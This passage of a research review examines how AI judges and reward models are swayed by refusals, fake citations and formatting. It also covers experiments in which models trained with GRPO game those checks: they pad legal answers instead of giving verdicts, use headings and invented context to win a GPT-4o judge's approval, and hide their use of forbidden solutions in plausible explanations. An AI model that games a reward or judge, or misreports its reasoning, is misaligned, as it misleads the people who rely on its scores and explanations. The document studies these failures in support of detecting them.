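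The grading instructions mattered as much as the model. A different prompt, modelled on Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT, instructed GPT-4o mini to ignore tone and framing and to look only for specific, convincing, usable harmful content. With that prompt, the refusal flipped 1.7% of the model's correct verdicts, down from 19.9% with the original prompt. The original had already warned that an answer can begin with a refusal and still be unsafe, so that warning alone was not enough to prevent the errors.

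Markers can even make a good judge stricter. Adding a disclaimer to harmful answers led Claude Haiku 4.5 to flag ten that it had missed, and it still flagged every one it had caught before. A disclaimer about danger is some evidence that dangerous material follows.

The study is a limited guide to the best current judges because it used small and mid-priced models, and the answers came from models two generations old. Two annotators checked a sample of 100 flips across the judges and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. The other 10 came from mistakes in the benchmark's labels.

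### Do fake sources sway judges?

In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, no judge meaningfully preferred the fake source. Some ignored it, and several penalised it, Command R most heavily.

An earlier paper, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues (2024), found the opposite. *Justice or Prejudice?* by Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) credits it with showing that made-up citations can make a judge less accurate, and *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) lists authority cues and attractive formatting among the weaknesses Chen's paper exposed.

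Ye and colleagues had a language model invent a plausible source for one of two answers, then checked whether each judge still chose the same answer as before. They used 150 pairs and also measured how often each judge repeated its verdict when nothing had changed.

| Judge | Same verdict, nothing changed | Same verdict, fake source added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 points |
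| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 points |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 points |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 point |

The difference is the best estimate of the fake source's effect, but it is rough because the repeat rate comes from a larger set of pairs. The fake source clearly affected ChatGPT's verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge most affected by apologies, changed its verdict hardly more often than it would have without a fake source. For every judge, fake web addresses had less effect than fake books or quotations.

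These percentages count changes in either direction, so they do not show that judges always moved towards the fake source. But Ye and colleagues describe cases where a judge gave the citation as a reason for its choice.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether authoritative references can turn a judge against the better answer. It started from pairs in which people had preferred one answer. A language model removed authoritative references from the better answer and added them to the worse one. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better, which left 380 pairs. The score is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewrite.

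| Judge | Flipped by fake authority | Flipped by attractive formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.8% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.9% | 22.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2% | 41.1% |

Fake references usually didn't change the stronger judges' verdicts, but tidy formatting on the worse answer misled them far more often. Reward models showed the same pattern. Fake references flipped the preferences of two recent Skywork models on 3.5% and 3.6% of pairs, while formatting flipped them on 22.2% and 20.4%. A policy trained against such a model would have more to gain from adding bold headings than from inventing references.

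Some of these flips would have happened without any bias, and the benchmark does not measure how many. Across all 12 kinds of bias it covers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. If the rewrites had only misled the model, it would rarely have gone from wrong to right. Removing a reference from the better answer can also make that answer slightly worse, which the check for preserved preferences would not always catch.

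As in the 2025 study, accuracy was a poor predictor of robustness. Two reward models were both about 83% accurate on the original pairs, but the various biases together flipped 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's.

The disagreement over fake sources is probably smaller than it looks, because the experiments asked judges different questions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked which answer was safer. Half of their pairs concerned child sexual abuse material and only 6% concerned misinformation, and a source doesn't make most harmful content safer. It may even make a false claim more persuasive and so more dangerous. The other two experiments asked which answer was better, and a real source can reasonably count in an answer's favour on that question.

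The fake sources differed as well. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attached the same generic reference to every answer, while the others had a language model invent one that fitted the answer. A judge may well discount an unrelated source. Nobody has varied the question and the type of source separately on the same judges, so it is unclear which difference matters more. The results do show that a well-chosen fake source can sway a judge that is rating quality, and that newer judges are swayed less often.

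Judges can still rely on such cues even when they can look things up. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which a judge could run its own checks on another agent's work. The task was to move 200 rows of data into a new database, and the judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived. But it had also received a false note, supposedly from an expert who had already screened the work. The judge deferred to the note, though it had the evidence to reject it, and failed the run with a score of 0.70. Without the note, the same judge gave 0.99. The note was not strictly a format marker, because it came from outside the answer.

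Xu, Li and colleagues looked for an explanation in the judge's internal activity. They tested seven kinds of cue, including inserted citations and claims that an answer had been carefully revised. In three open-weight judges, each kind of cue shifted that activity in a characteristic direction. When the researchers added the shift themselves, the judge scored answers without the cue as if they contained it. When they subtracted the shift, scores on answers with the cue moved back towards normal. Random shifts of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

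The same measurements can help predict bad verdicts. A simple predictor using the internal directions was given pairs of answers, one that the judge would mark down because of a cue and one that it would score fairly. It told them apart 82% of the time on new benchmarks, compared with about 63% for a predictor that used only the text. The first predictor requires access to the judge's internals, which users of commercial models do not have.

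### What citations do for human readers

Reward models often learn from people's preferences, so a taste for markers among readers can carry over into training.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the chatbot site cut to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer and some saw five. About half of those who saw citations got relevant links, and the rest got random links from other people's questions.

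Answers without citations had an average trust rating of 7.73, answers with one citation 8.10, and answers with five 8.17. The increase from none to one was statistically significant, but the increase from one to five was not. None of the citations, relevant or random, showed where GPT-4 had found its information. The site searched Google for the finished answer and attached the top results. Gao and colleagues used a similar set-up when they added citations to answers written from memory.

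Ding and colleagues' estimates only weakly support their conclusion that citations raise trust even when they are random. In their regression, having citations adds 0.394 points and having random ones subtracts 0.268, so random citations come out about 0.13 points ahead of no citations. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

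The trust penalty for random citations is hard to explain, because participants rarely saw where the citations led. Relevant and random citations both appeared as numbers in brackets, and participants had to move the mouse over a number to see the address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Part of the penalty may reflect differences between the people in each group.

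The low rate of checking is arguably the more useful result. Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less, but that may be because doubtful people are more likely to check. Checked answers with random citations had an average trust rating of 7.55, not significantly different from answers with no citations. People who found a random link did not trust the chatbot less on later questions.

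Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied preferences on a much larger scale. Between March and May 2025, visitors to a public website put questions to two anonymous AI models with web search and could vote for the better answer. The data set has 12,652 votes on 13 models. To estimate what influenced the votes, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which in simplified form is

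$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta d)}}$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the general strengths of the two models, $d$ is the normalised difference between their answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, and $\beta$ is the weight that the votes imply for that feature.

The number of citations had a weight of 0.209. If two models are otherwise equal, a one-unit lead on the normalised scale raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. Length had a larger weight, 0.334.

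The researchers then used a language model to check whether the citations supported the text. It split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and compared each claim with the page it cited. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so either kind would raise the chance of winning to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, which might mean that readers noticed some of them or that there were too few to measure an effect.

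Miroyan and colleagues stress that their data are correlational. An answer that makes more claims has room for more citations, both supporting and irrelevant, and readers may have liked it for the claims. "Irrelevant" citations also range from invented connections to inferences that go only slightly beyond the source. Replacing supporting links with irrelevant ones in the same answers would be a better test of whether the citations themselves sway readers. Ding and colleagues ran a similar experiment, and their readers mostly did not look at the links.

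The two studies disagree on whether more citations are better. Ding and colleagues found almost no gain from five citations over one, while Search Arena users favoured longer lists. This may be because people who see two answers side by side can notice that one has twice as many sources, while people who rate one answer at a time have nothing to compare it with.

Readers in Search Arena also slightly preferred answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disfavored answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the losing answers and suggest that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad or out of date for the question. So voters paid some attention to sources, even though their votes barely distinguished citations that supported a claim from irrelevant ones. A reward model trained on such votes would get little signal for learning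 that distinction.

### When the citation is in the prompt

A citation can also influence the model that writes the answer. Here the model responds to a claim, sometimes given with a source, rather than grading someone's work.

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim appeared with no citation, a real one or an invented one. An AI judge with access to the right answer then marked the response as a hallucination or not. Averaged over true and false claims, the error rate rose in all seven models when a citation was added, whether real or invented.

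The models reacted differently to false claims, however. The table shows what an invented citation did compared with no citation.

| Model | Errors on true claims | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 points | Fewer |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +19.6 points | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 points | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 points | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 points | More |
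| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 points | More |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 points | No clear change |

The drop on false claims ranged from 6.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. The rise for the Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini was at most 4.6 points.

Khurana and colleagues describe the overall result as a failure to reason under the pressure of authority, but suspicion of the citations seems to explain the results for Llama, GPT and Claude better. A model that deferred to citations would accept more claims, true and false, and so make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. These three did the opposite, which suggests that the invented source made them more likely to reject the claim it accompanied. That would fit the behavior of the judges that marked answers down for a fake source. The Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both true and false claims, which neither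 deference nor suspicion explains on its own.

Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points for GPT-5.4 mini, so the models were not just detecting fabrications. The journal's prestige made almost no difference, but the citation's placement did. Putting the source at the start of the sentence was one of the two most harmful formats in five of the models.

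Two features of the benchmark are reasons for caution. The largest effects were in general knowledge, where Llama and Claude erred on about 77% of true claims with an invented citation. The claims in that category came from Wikipedia and had no scholarly sources, so the researchers borrowed "real" citations from the other subjects, and a model would have been right to find them odd. The judge also gave only a yes-or-no label, so a response that accepted the claim but questioned the source could have received the same mark as one that denied the claim.

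## What happens when a model is trained against a check that scores appearance?

A model trained against a check that scores appearance usually learns to produce the appearance. The check determines what the model loses. In three recent experiments, models stopped answering questions, got a judge to accept wrong answers, or left a forbidden shortcut out of their explanations.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

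Two of the three experiments used GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, the check scores each one, and the method computes an *advantage* for every answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage, which scored above the mean, more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a long answer scores above the mean because of one citation, training reinforces all of its text.

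Suppose a model writes four answers to a yes-or-no legal question, and the check rewards citations, legal terms and length. Only the shortest gives a verdict, which is correct.

| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer: Yes" | −1.1 | −1.37 |
| Short discussion, no verdict | 0 | −0.41 |
| Longer discussion with a citation, no verdict | 1 | +0.46 |
| Longest discussion with more citations, no verdict | 2 | +1.32 |

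The mean score is 0.475 and the standard deviation is 1.15, so the correct answer gets an advantage of (−1.1 − 0.475) / 1.15 = −1.37. Training makes it rarer, because nothing in the score depends on being right. (These figures use the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the squared deviations by the number of answers. Dividing by one less, as some software does, gives −1.18. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.)

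With a bonus of 1 for correctness, the bare answer would score −0.1 and still come last. The bonus would have to exceed 2.1 for the answer to score above the group's mean.

Only score differences within a group affect the advantages. If all four answers had the same number of citations, the citations would add the same amount to every score and the advantages would not change. A model therefore has to produce a marker in some of its answers, perhaps by chance, before GRPO can make that marker more common.

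### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, built a check of this kind on purpose. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The prompt told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward was

$$r = 1.0\,\tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{l} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

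where $\tilde{c}$, $\tilde{l}$ and $\tilde{w}$ stand for the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the number of words. Each is measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at three in either direction. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, the figure used in the table above.

Training ran for 476 steps, with eight answers to each of four questions per step. Sahoo and Shenk then used 320 other questions to compare the model before and after training.

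| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of responses with a readable answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when it answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

After training, the model wrote about eleven times as many citations and legal terms and nearly stopped giving answers. Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, to zero on nine of them. In one example, the untrained model correctly replied "Answer: Yes" to a question about a consumer contract. The trained model wrote 203 words about the clause without giving a verdict, a citation or a legal term.

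Accuracy fell almost entirely because the model answered fewer questions. The untrained model answered 288 of the 320 questions and got 160 right (56%), only slightly better than guessing. The trained model answered 35 and got 23 right (66%). With so few answers, its true rate could be anywhere from 49% to 79%, so the improvement may be due to chance. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54% to 20%, but the trained model answered only five and got one right. The experiment doesn't show whether the model became better or worse at law.

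Length caused the damage, though it added little to the reward directly. The length score stops rising at about 308 words, three standard deviations above the average of 108, so one standard deviation is about 67 words. At 0.3 points per standard deviation, the 86 extra words were worth about 0.39 points. The average reward rose by about 2.2 points during training, so more than four-fifths of the gain came from citations and legal terms. Longer responses have more room for both, so length would also have raised the reward indirectly.

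### Did the model learn not to answer?

Sahoo and Shenk call the result the Saul Goodman effect, after the lawyer in a television series, and describe it as strategic abstention. Their supporting proof, Proposition 3.2, assumes that the model can write equally long text, with as many citations and legal terms, whether or not it gives a verdict. Under that assumption, a model that never gives a verdict earns at least as much reward as any model whose text has the same surface features, and more than a model that sometimes gives short answers such as "Answer: Yes".

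The proof shows only that the reward favours length, which is less than the name suggests. The strict advantage comes from comparing long texts with short ones. The reward depends only on a text's features, so two models whose texts have the same features get the same reward, even if one always adds a verdict to a long discussion and the other never does. When there is room for a verdict, the formula slightly favours giving one, because the words "Answer: Yes" add about 0.009 points.

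Responses usually had no room for a verdict. They were limited to 256 tokens in both training and the test, but the reward for length kept rising well past that point. The average response grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to 250 over the second half, and to exactly 256 at the end. Because the prompt asked for the verdict last, a model still discussing the question at token 256 could not give one, even if it would have done so with more space.

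Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to prefer not answering or the limit cut off its answer line. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish the two. If most responses then ended in a verdict, the model would have learned to write at length, and the limit would have caused the apparent abstention. This explanation is more likely because the reward gave the model a strong incentive to write more and almost none to withhold a verdict.

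Either way, the reward caused the failure, and someone using the model under the same limit would get 200 words of legal prose and no answer. But the two explanations call for different fixes. If the model had run out of space, it might recover if the prompt asked for the verdict first or if the length reward stopped rising before the limit. Sahoo and Shenk recommend both changes. If the model had learned to avoid verdicts, it would need a penalty for leaving them out or a reward for correct ones. Sahoo and Shenk estimate that the reward for a correct answer would have to exceed about two points for a bare answer to score competitively, which is close to the 2.1 in the example of four answers.

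The study used one model, one set of weights in the formula and one random seed, so the exact numbers could change in a second run. Harm on this scale is also not inevitable. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for the format of its answers to questions about charts increased its reward 4.7-fold, and its accuracy rose slightly, 1.1-fold. The reward had almost stopped measuring accuracy, but training on it did no visible harm, which fits the weak form of Goodhart's law.

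### The 89.3% that was not a hallucination rate

In an early workshop abstract of the legal study, Sahoo and Shenk made a much stronger claim about the new citations, writing that 89.3% of the citations after training were "structurally implausible hallucinations". The full paper withdraws this reading and explains where the number came from.

The figure of 0.893 is 1 minus the average Citation Plausibility Rate, which was 0.107 over 84 responses. To calculate the rate, a program extracts the citations from each response and checks their form. A case name passes if both parties' names have at least three letters, and a reference to a volume of court reports passes if its volume, page and year fall within plausible ranges. A response's score is the share of its citations that pass, or 0 if it has no readable citations.

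Nine responses with flawless citations and 75 with none would average 0.107 over the 84 responses. The 89.3% was therefore the share of responses in which the program found no citation. The program found 12 case names in all, eight of them distinct, and all 12 passed.

Nobody knows how many of the 12 were fabricated, because Sahoo and Shenk did not look them up in a case database. *Boxx v. Long* appeared five times, which they take as a sign of a memorised pattern. *Bowers v. Hardy* resembles *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a well-known Supreme Court case. But the program kept only one word of each party's name, so "Shoe v. Washington" is probably *International Shoe v. Washington*, which is real. The experiment shows that rewarding citations produces more text in the form of citations. Without a lookup, we can't tell whether a check for verified citations would have rewarded any of the 12.

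### Diagnostics that missed the problem

Sahoo and Shenk also designed scores to warn developers of this kind of failure. One of them, the Confidence Theater Score, was meant to measure how lawyerly a response looks on a scale from 0 to 1, but it depended almost entirely on length. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, and after training it was close to its maximum for nearly every response, right or wrong. Because the score was built from the same features as the reward, it could not serve as an independent check on the reward.

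Another diagnostic, the Regret Gap, compares the reward with a measure of correctness. In simplified form,

$$\text{RG} = \Delta p - \alpha\,\Delta q$$

where $\Delta p$ is the rise in the reward since the start of training, $\Delta q$ is the rise in correctness, and $\alpha$ puts the two on the same scale. The gap ended at about 1.1, which correctly signals that the reward had risen without a matching rise in correctness. The method sets $\alpha$ during the first tenth of training, on the assumption that reward and correctness move together in that period. They did not. Accuracy on the 84 questions was 50% at step 15 and 33% at step 45, while the reward was rising.

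The correctness score was a poor way to detect the collapse. It gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, so a model that guesses and a model that doesn't answer both average about zero. On the 320 test questions, the score would have fallen only from 0.10 before training to 0.03 afterwards, even though the model had stopped answering seven-eighths of the questions it used to answer. The collapse was immediately clear from the share of responses with a readable answer.

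### An accident with a judge

The formula for the legal reward did not measure correctness. A reward that does compare answers with the truth can still favor appearance if appearance influences the judge making the comparison. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes such a case, found by accident in a project on teaching models when to decline unanswerable questions.

The researchers used GRPO to train each of four models on four mixtures of rewards, for 16 runs in all. One reward used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer and gave it 1 point if it judged the answer correct and 0 otherwise. The researchers then tested the models on SimpleQA, which was not used in training, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

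Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. The other trained Qwen3-4B on the HotpotQA reward alone. In that run, the share of SimpleQA answers judged correct stayed near 5% for about 400 steps and then jumped to about 95%. A model with only 4 billion parameters is unlikely to learn that many obscure facts from unrelated questions.

Su then searched the answers to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions for the reference answer or its main words. GPT-4o judged 47 answers (31.3%) correct, but 40 of those did not contain the reference, and only 10 of all 150 answers (6.7%) did. The post treats this sample as the cleaner measurement but does not explain why the judged rate is so far below the training curve's 95%. Before training, the judge had accepted eight answers, and 12 had contained the reference. The judge therefore accepted almost six times as many answers after training, although the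 model's knowledge had not improved. A search for words can miss a correct answer in different wording, but to explain this result it would have to miss dozens of correct answers from this model and hardly any from the others.

Random variation in the judge could not explain the gap either. GPT-4o graded the same answers five more times and accepted between 32% and 34% of them each time.

On HotpotQA, 59% of the model's answers now had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a section of made-up "Key context", compared with at most 13%. The answers were also longer and had more bullet points and bold text.

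### What the reformatting test showed

To test whether the judge had favored answers because of their layout, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to several models' answers without changing their content. GPT-4o then judged the new versions. A second test used a newer OpenAI model for the rewriting.

| Model, on SimpleQA | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
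| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on mixed rewards | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |

Rewriting raised the ordinary models' scores by 12 to 17 points, which suggests that the judge gives structured answers higher scores in general. Su also argues that the HotpotQA-only model "barely moves" because it had already found the style the judge scores highest. This fits the results on HotpotQA, where the model's score fell by 4 to 5 points in both tests. On SimpleQA, however, GPT-4o's rewriting raised the model's score by 10 points, almost as much as for the other models, so its style could still be improved for the judge.

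The test is weakened because a strong model did the rewriting and may have corrected some answers, despite the instruction to leave them alone. Counting how many rewritten answers contained the reference would have shown this. The reverse test, stripping the headings and invented context from the successful answers to see whether the judge still accepts them, would also be useful. Ordinary answers reached only 17% to 22% after rewriting, well short of 31.3%, so layout alone may not account for the whole effect. The invented context may also have helped by giving the judge apparent reasons to accept the answer.

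The project then replaced the judge's long prompt, which included worked examples and rules for special cases. The new prompt is five lines long and tells the judge to check only whether the answer means the same as the reference. The project also removed randomness from the judge's output. Su reports no further cases of reward hacking in the many training runs since then.

The shorter prompt may well be better, but the evidence is thin. Only one run in 16 had gone wrong under the old prompt. If that rate had stayed the same, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no case in the next 16 runs and an 8% chance of none in the next 40. The later runs also used other models and data. Nobody reports repeating the original run with the old judge and a different random seed, so it is unclear whether that combination of model and reward fails regularly or failed once. The case shows that GRPO can find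 a weakness in a judge that nobody planted, but not how often this happens.

### Planting the bias on purpose

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled version of this experiment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO against a judge whose bias they chose. The reward was an ordinary AI judge's score, plus 0.5 whenever a second judge found a particular feature in the answer. Because they recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the model began to get the bonus by giving lower-quality answers.

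Eight training runs covered four features (certain words, blessings, self-praise and a fixed layout) on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health questions. In six of the runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478.

The model began to exploit the layout bonus at about step 301 on the instruction tasks, but never did on the health questions. Wang and colleagues think the layout was too rare in health answers for the model to come across it often enough. The layout also spread more slowly than the other features, probably because it was harder to produce. When asked directly, the untrained model got the layout right 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

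The model also tended to exploit a feature earlier if, in the first 60 steps, the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. GRPO would produce this pattern because it reinforces everything in an answer that scores well. A marker that is good evidence of quality at the start of training may therefore be the first to become unreliable. This might also help explain the 400 uneventful steps in Su's run, although nobody has checked.

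Training on the instruction tasks without a bonus raised the model's score on a strict instruction-following test from 31.7 to 33.3. With the layout bonus, the score fell to 27.3, and with the self-praise bonus it fell to 23.7. On a general benchmark graded by an AI judge, however, training with the self-praise bonus led to a score of 10.5, compared with 8.5 for training without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge gave higher scores for the same habits that training had rewarded. Each setting had only one run, so the small differences are uncertain.

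### A plausible account of the reasoning

A judge with the reference answer can at least check whether the final answer is right, but it can't see how the model arrived at it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reward model scores the reasoning and the answer as one text. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) examined what happens when the reasoning leaves out something the reward model would mark down.

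In one setting, Llama 3.1 8B received multiple-choice algebra problems with a "math book" that included the solution to each problem, and was instructed not to use the solutions. In a second setting, it had to choose a male or female pronoun in a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

To test whether the model used the forbidden information, Ferreira and colleagues asked again with the solution replaced by one to an unrelated problem, or the profession replaced by a neutral word such as "person". Before any training in the experiment, the model got 74.8% of the problems right with the solution in the prompt and 56.7% without it. It mentioned using the solutions in only 1.6% of its explanations, so it was already hiding its reliance on them, or at least failing to report it.

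The reward model gave the model a further incentive to use the solutions and hide it. Ferreira and colleagues had another model write correct and incorrect answers to 200 problems, with or without an admission of using the solutions. Correct answers scored higher than wrong ones, but among correct answers, those that admitted breaking the instruction scored lower than those that did not. The reward model could not distinguish a model that solved the problem from one that copied the solution and described a plausible method. Here the marker is an explanation that reads as if the model had followed the instruction.

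In a test without training, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On the algebra problems, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy without the solutions also rose, from 56.4% to 78.6%, so most of this gain was probably real. The pronoun task gives clearer evidence of harm. The rate of stereotypical choices rose from 56.7% to 72.4% when the profession was visible, but only from 49.1% to 51.5% when it was not.

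They then trained the model by preference optimisation, pairing the answers the reward model ranked first and last out of ten. An explanation counted as unfaithful if it did not mention the forbidden information and the answer was correct or stereotypical only when that information was present.

### Showing the reward model what the model used

Ferreira and colleagues tried to close this gap by giving the reward model causal information. Before it scored an answer, they ran the question again without the forbidden information. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the reward model's input in which the answering model appeared to admit using the solutions or a stereotype. The reward model could then give the answer a lower score.

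They tested two rules for adding the sentence. The broad rule added it whenever the two answers differed. The narrow rule added it only if the original answer was the correct or stereotypical one and the other was not. The broad rule is easier to use because it needs no answer key. The table gives the share of explanations that were unfaithful with the larger of two reward models. "Majority" means the most common of 16 sampled answers counted.

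| Training | Algebra, single answer | Algebra, majority | Pronouns, single answer | Pronouns, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| With the broad rule | 28.3% | 35.2% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| With the narrow rule | 23.6% | 32.5% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

Ordinary preference optimisation made explanations less faithful in all four columns. Adding causal information more than reversed this on the pronoun task but helped little on the algebra problems, where the broad rule did slightly worse than no information. Training with the smaller reward model did not always cause harm. On the pronoun task, it reduced unfaithful explanations from 14.1% to 9.8% by the majority measure, and causal information reduced them further.

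The added sentence might have worked only because the reward model gives lower scores to answers containing such admissions, whether or not they are true. As a control, Ferreira and colleagues added it to every answer when choosing the best of 16, and this had little effect. This control is weak because adding the sentence to all 16 answers lowers all their scores and leaves the ranking much the same. Adding it to answers at random would have better tested whether the information mattered.

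The method needs a version of the prompt without the forbidden information. Researchers can write one easily if they planted that information themselves, but it is much harder when nobody knows which part of a long prompt influenced the answer. The two settings are also artificial, and an AI judge decided whether an explanation admitted the shortcut. The judge did this well for algebra but often marked explanations as admitting stereotyping when they did not. The results are averages over three training runs, though, and were similar for a smaller Llama model.

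The same limit applies to the faithfulness of citations, which Wallat and colleagues tested. A reward model that is given only the finished text will reward a citation that the writing model attached afterwards as much as a faithful one.

### What the rewards paid for and who noticed

| | Paid for | Lost | Noticed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo and Shenk | Citations, legal terms and length, by design | Answers to most questions | Counting readable answers |
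| Su | Headings, bullet points and invented context, by accident | The judge's value as a measure of accuracy | A sudden jump, then a search for the reference answers |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Explanations that do not admit a shortcut | Some of the explanations' faithfulness | Removing the shortcut from the prompt |

The harm differed in each case. The legal model became useless under its token limit. Su's model retained about as much knowledge as before, and the main harm was to anyone who trusted the judge's score. Ferreira and colleagues' models often became more accurate, and only their explanations got worse. This last failure would be the hardest for a user to spot, because the answer is right and the explanation sounds reasonable.

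In each case the reward was rising or high when the problem appeared, so it gave no warning. The researchers found the problem with a measurement that the reward did not include, and in all three cases they had the correct or stereotypical answer to every question. They also chose or knew the reward, so the experiments cannot establish what happened to released models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* stresses that nobody set out to train the behaviour in those models.

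### When there is no answer key

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers often compare the training judge with a better one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. Two runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and two used a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. Three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

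With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had started marking as met. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. The weak judge often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or were only on the right topic. With the strong judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the newly credited criteria, and this share did not trend upward.

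The panel can also make mistakes, but *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why comparing two imperfect judges can still reveal reward hacking. If a judge always scores too high by the same amount, that constant error cannot make one judge's scores rise during training while the other's fall. The argument does not cover a bias that both judges share, such as favoring headings, because both scores would then rise together.

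A better judge also cannot fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Strong judges preferred the model trained with the stronger judge when they compared answers using the rubric, but they preferred the original, untrained model when they compared answers without it. The trained model had improved mostly on completeness and on criteria that check whether an answer mentions something, but had become less factually correct, relevant and concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a rubric made up largely of things to mention encourages longer answers with more claims, and so more chances to be wrong. Their evidence for this is correlational, but it fits the legal experiment, where the reward also counted what was present without checking whether it was right.

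## Does ordinary post-training make models fabricate citations?

Post-trained models invent citations far more often than their base models, largely because they cite far more often. It is still unclear whether rewarding answers that look sourced causes this, because nobody has varied that reward in ordinary training and measured the result.

### Three explanations

A model may invent a reference because it does not know a real one. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, it is well established that models make up more about concepts that are rarer in their training text. If missing knowledge were the only cause, fabrication would depend on how obscure a work is, and post-training would matter little because it probably teaches a model few new facts about the literature.

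Training may also reward answers that look sourced. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones, so a reward model trained on their choices scores a plausible made-up answer above an admission of ignorance. If so, fabrication should rise during post-training, especially in stages that use preferences or rewards, and it should appear even when nobody asks for sources.

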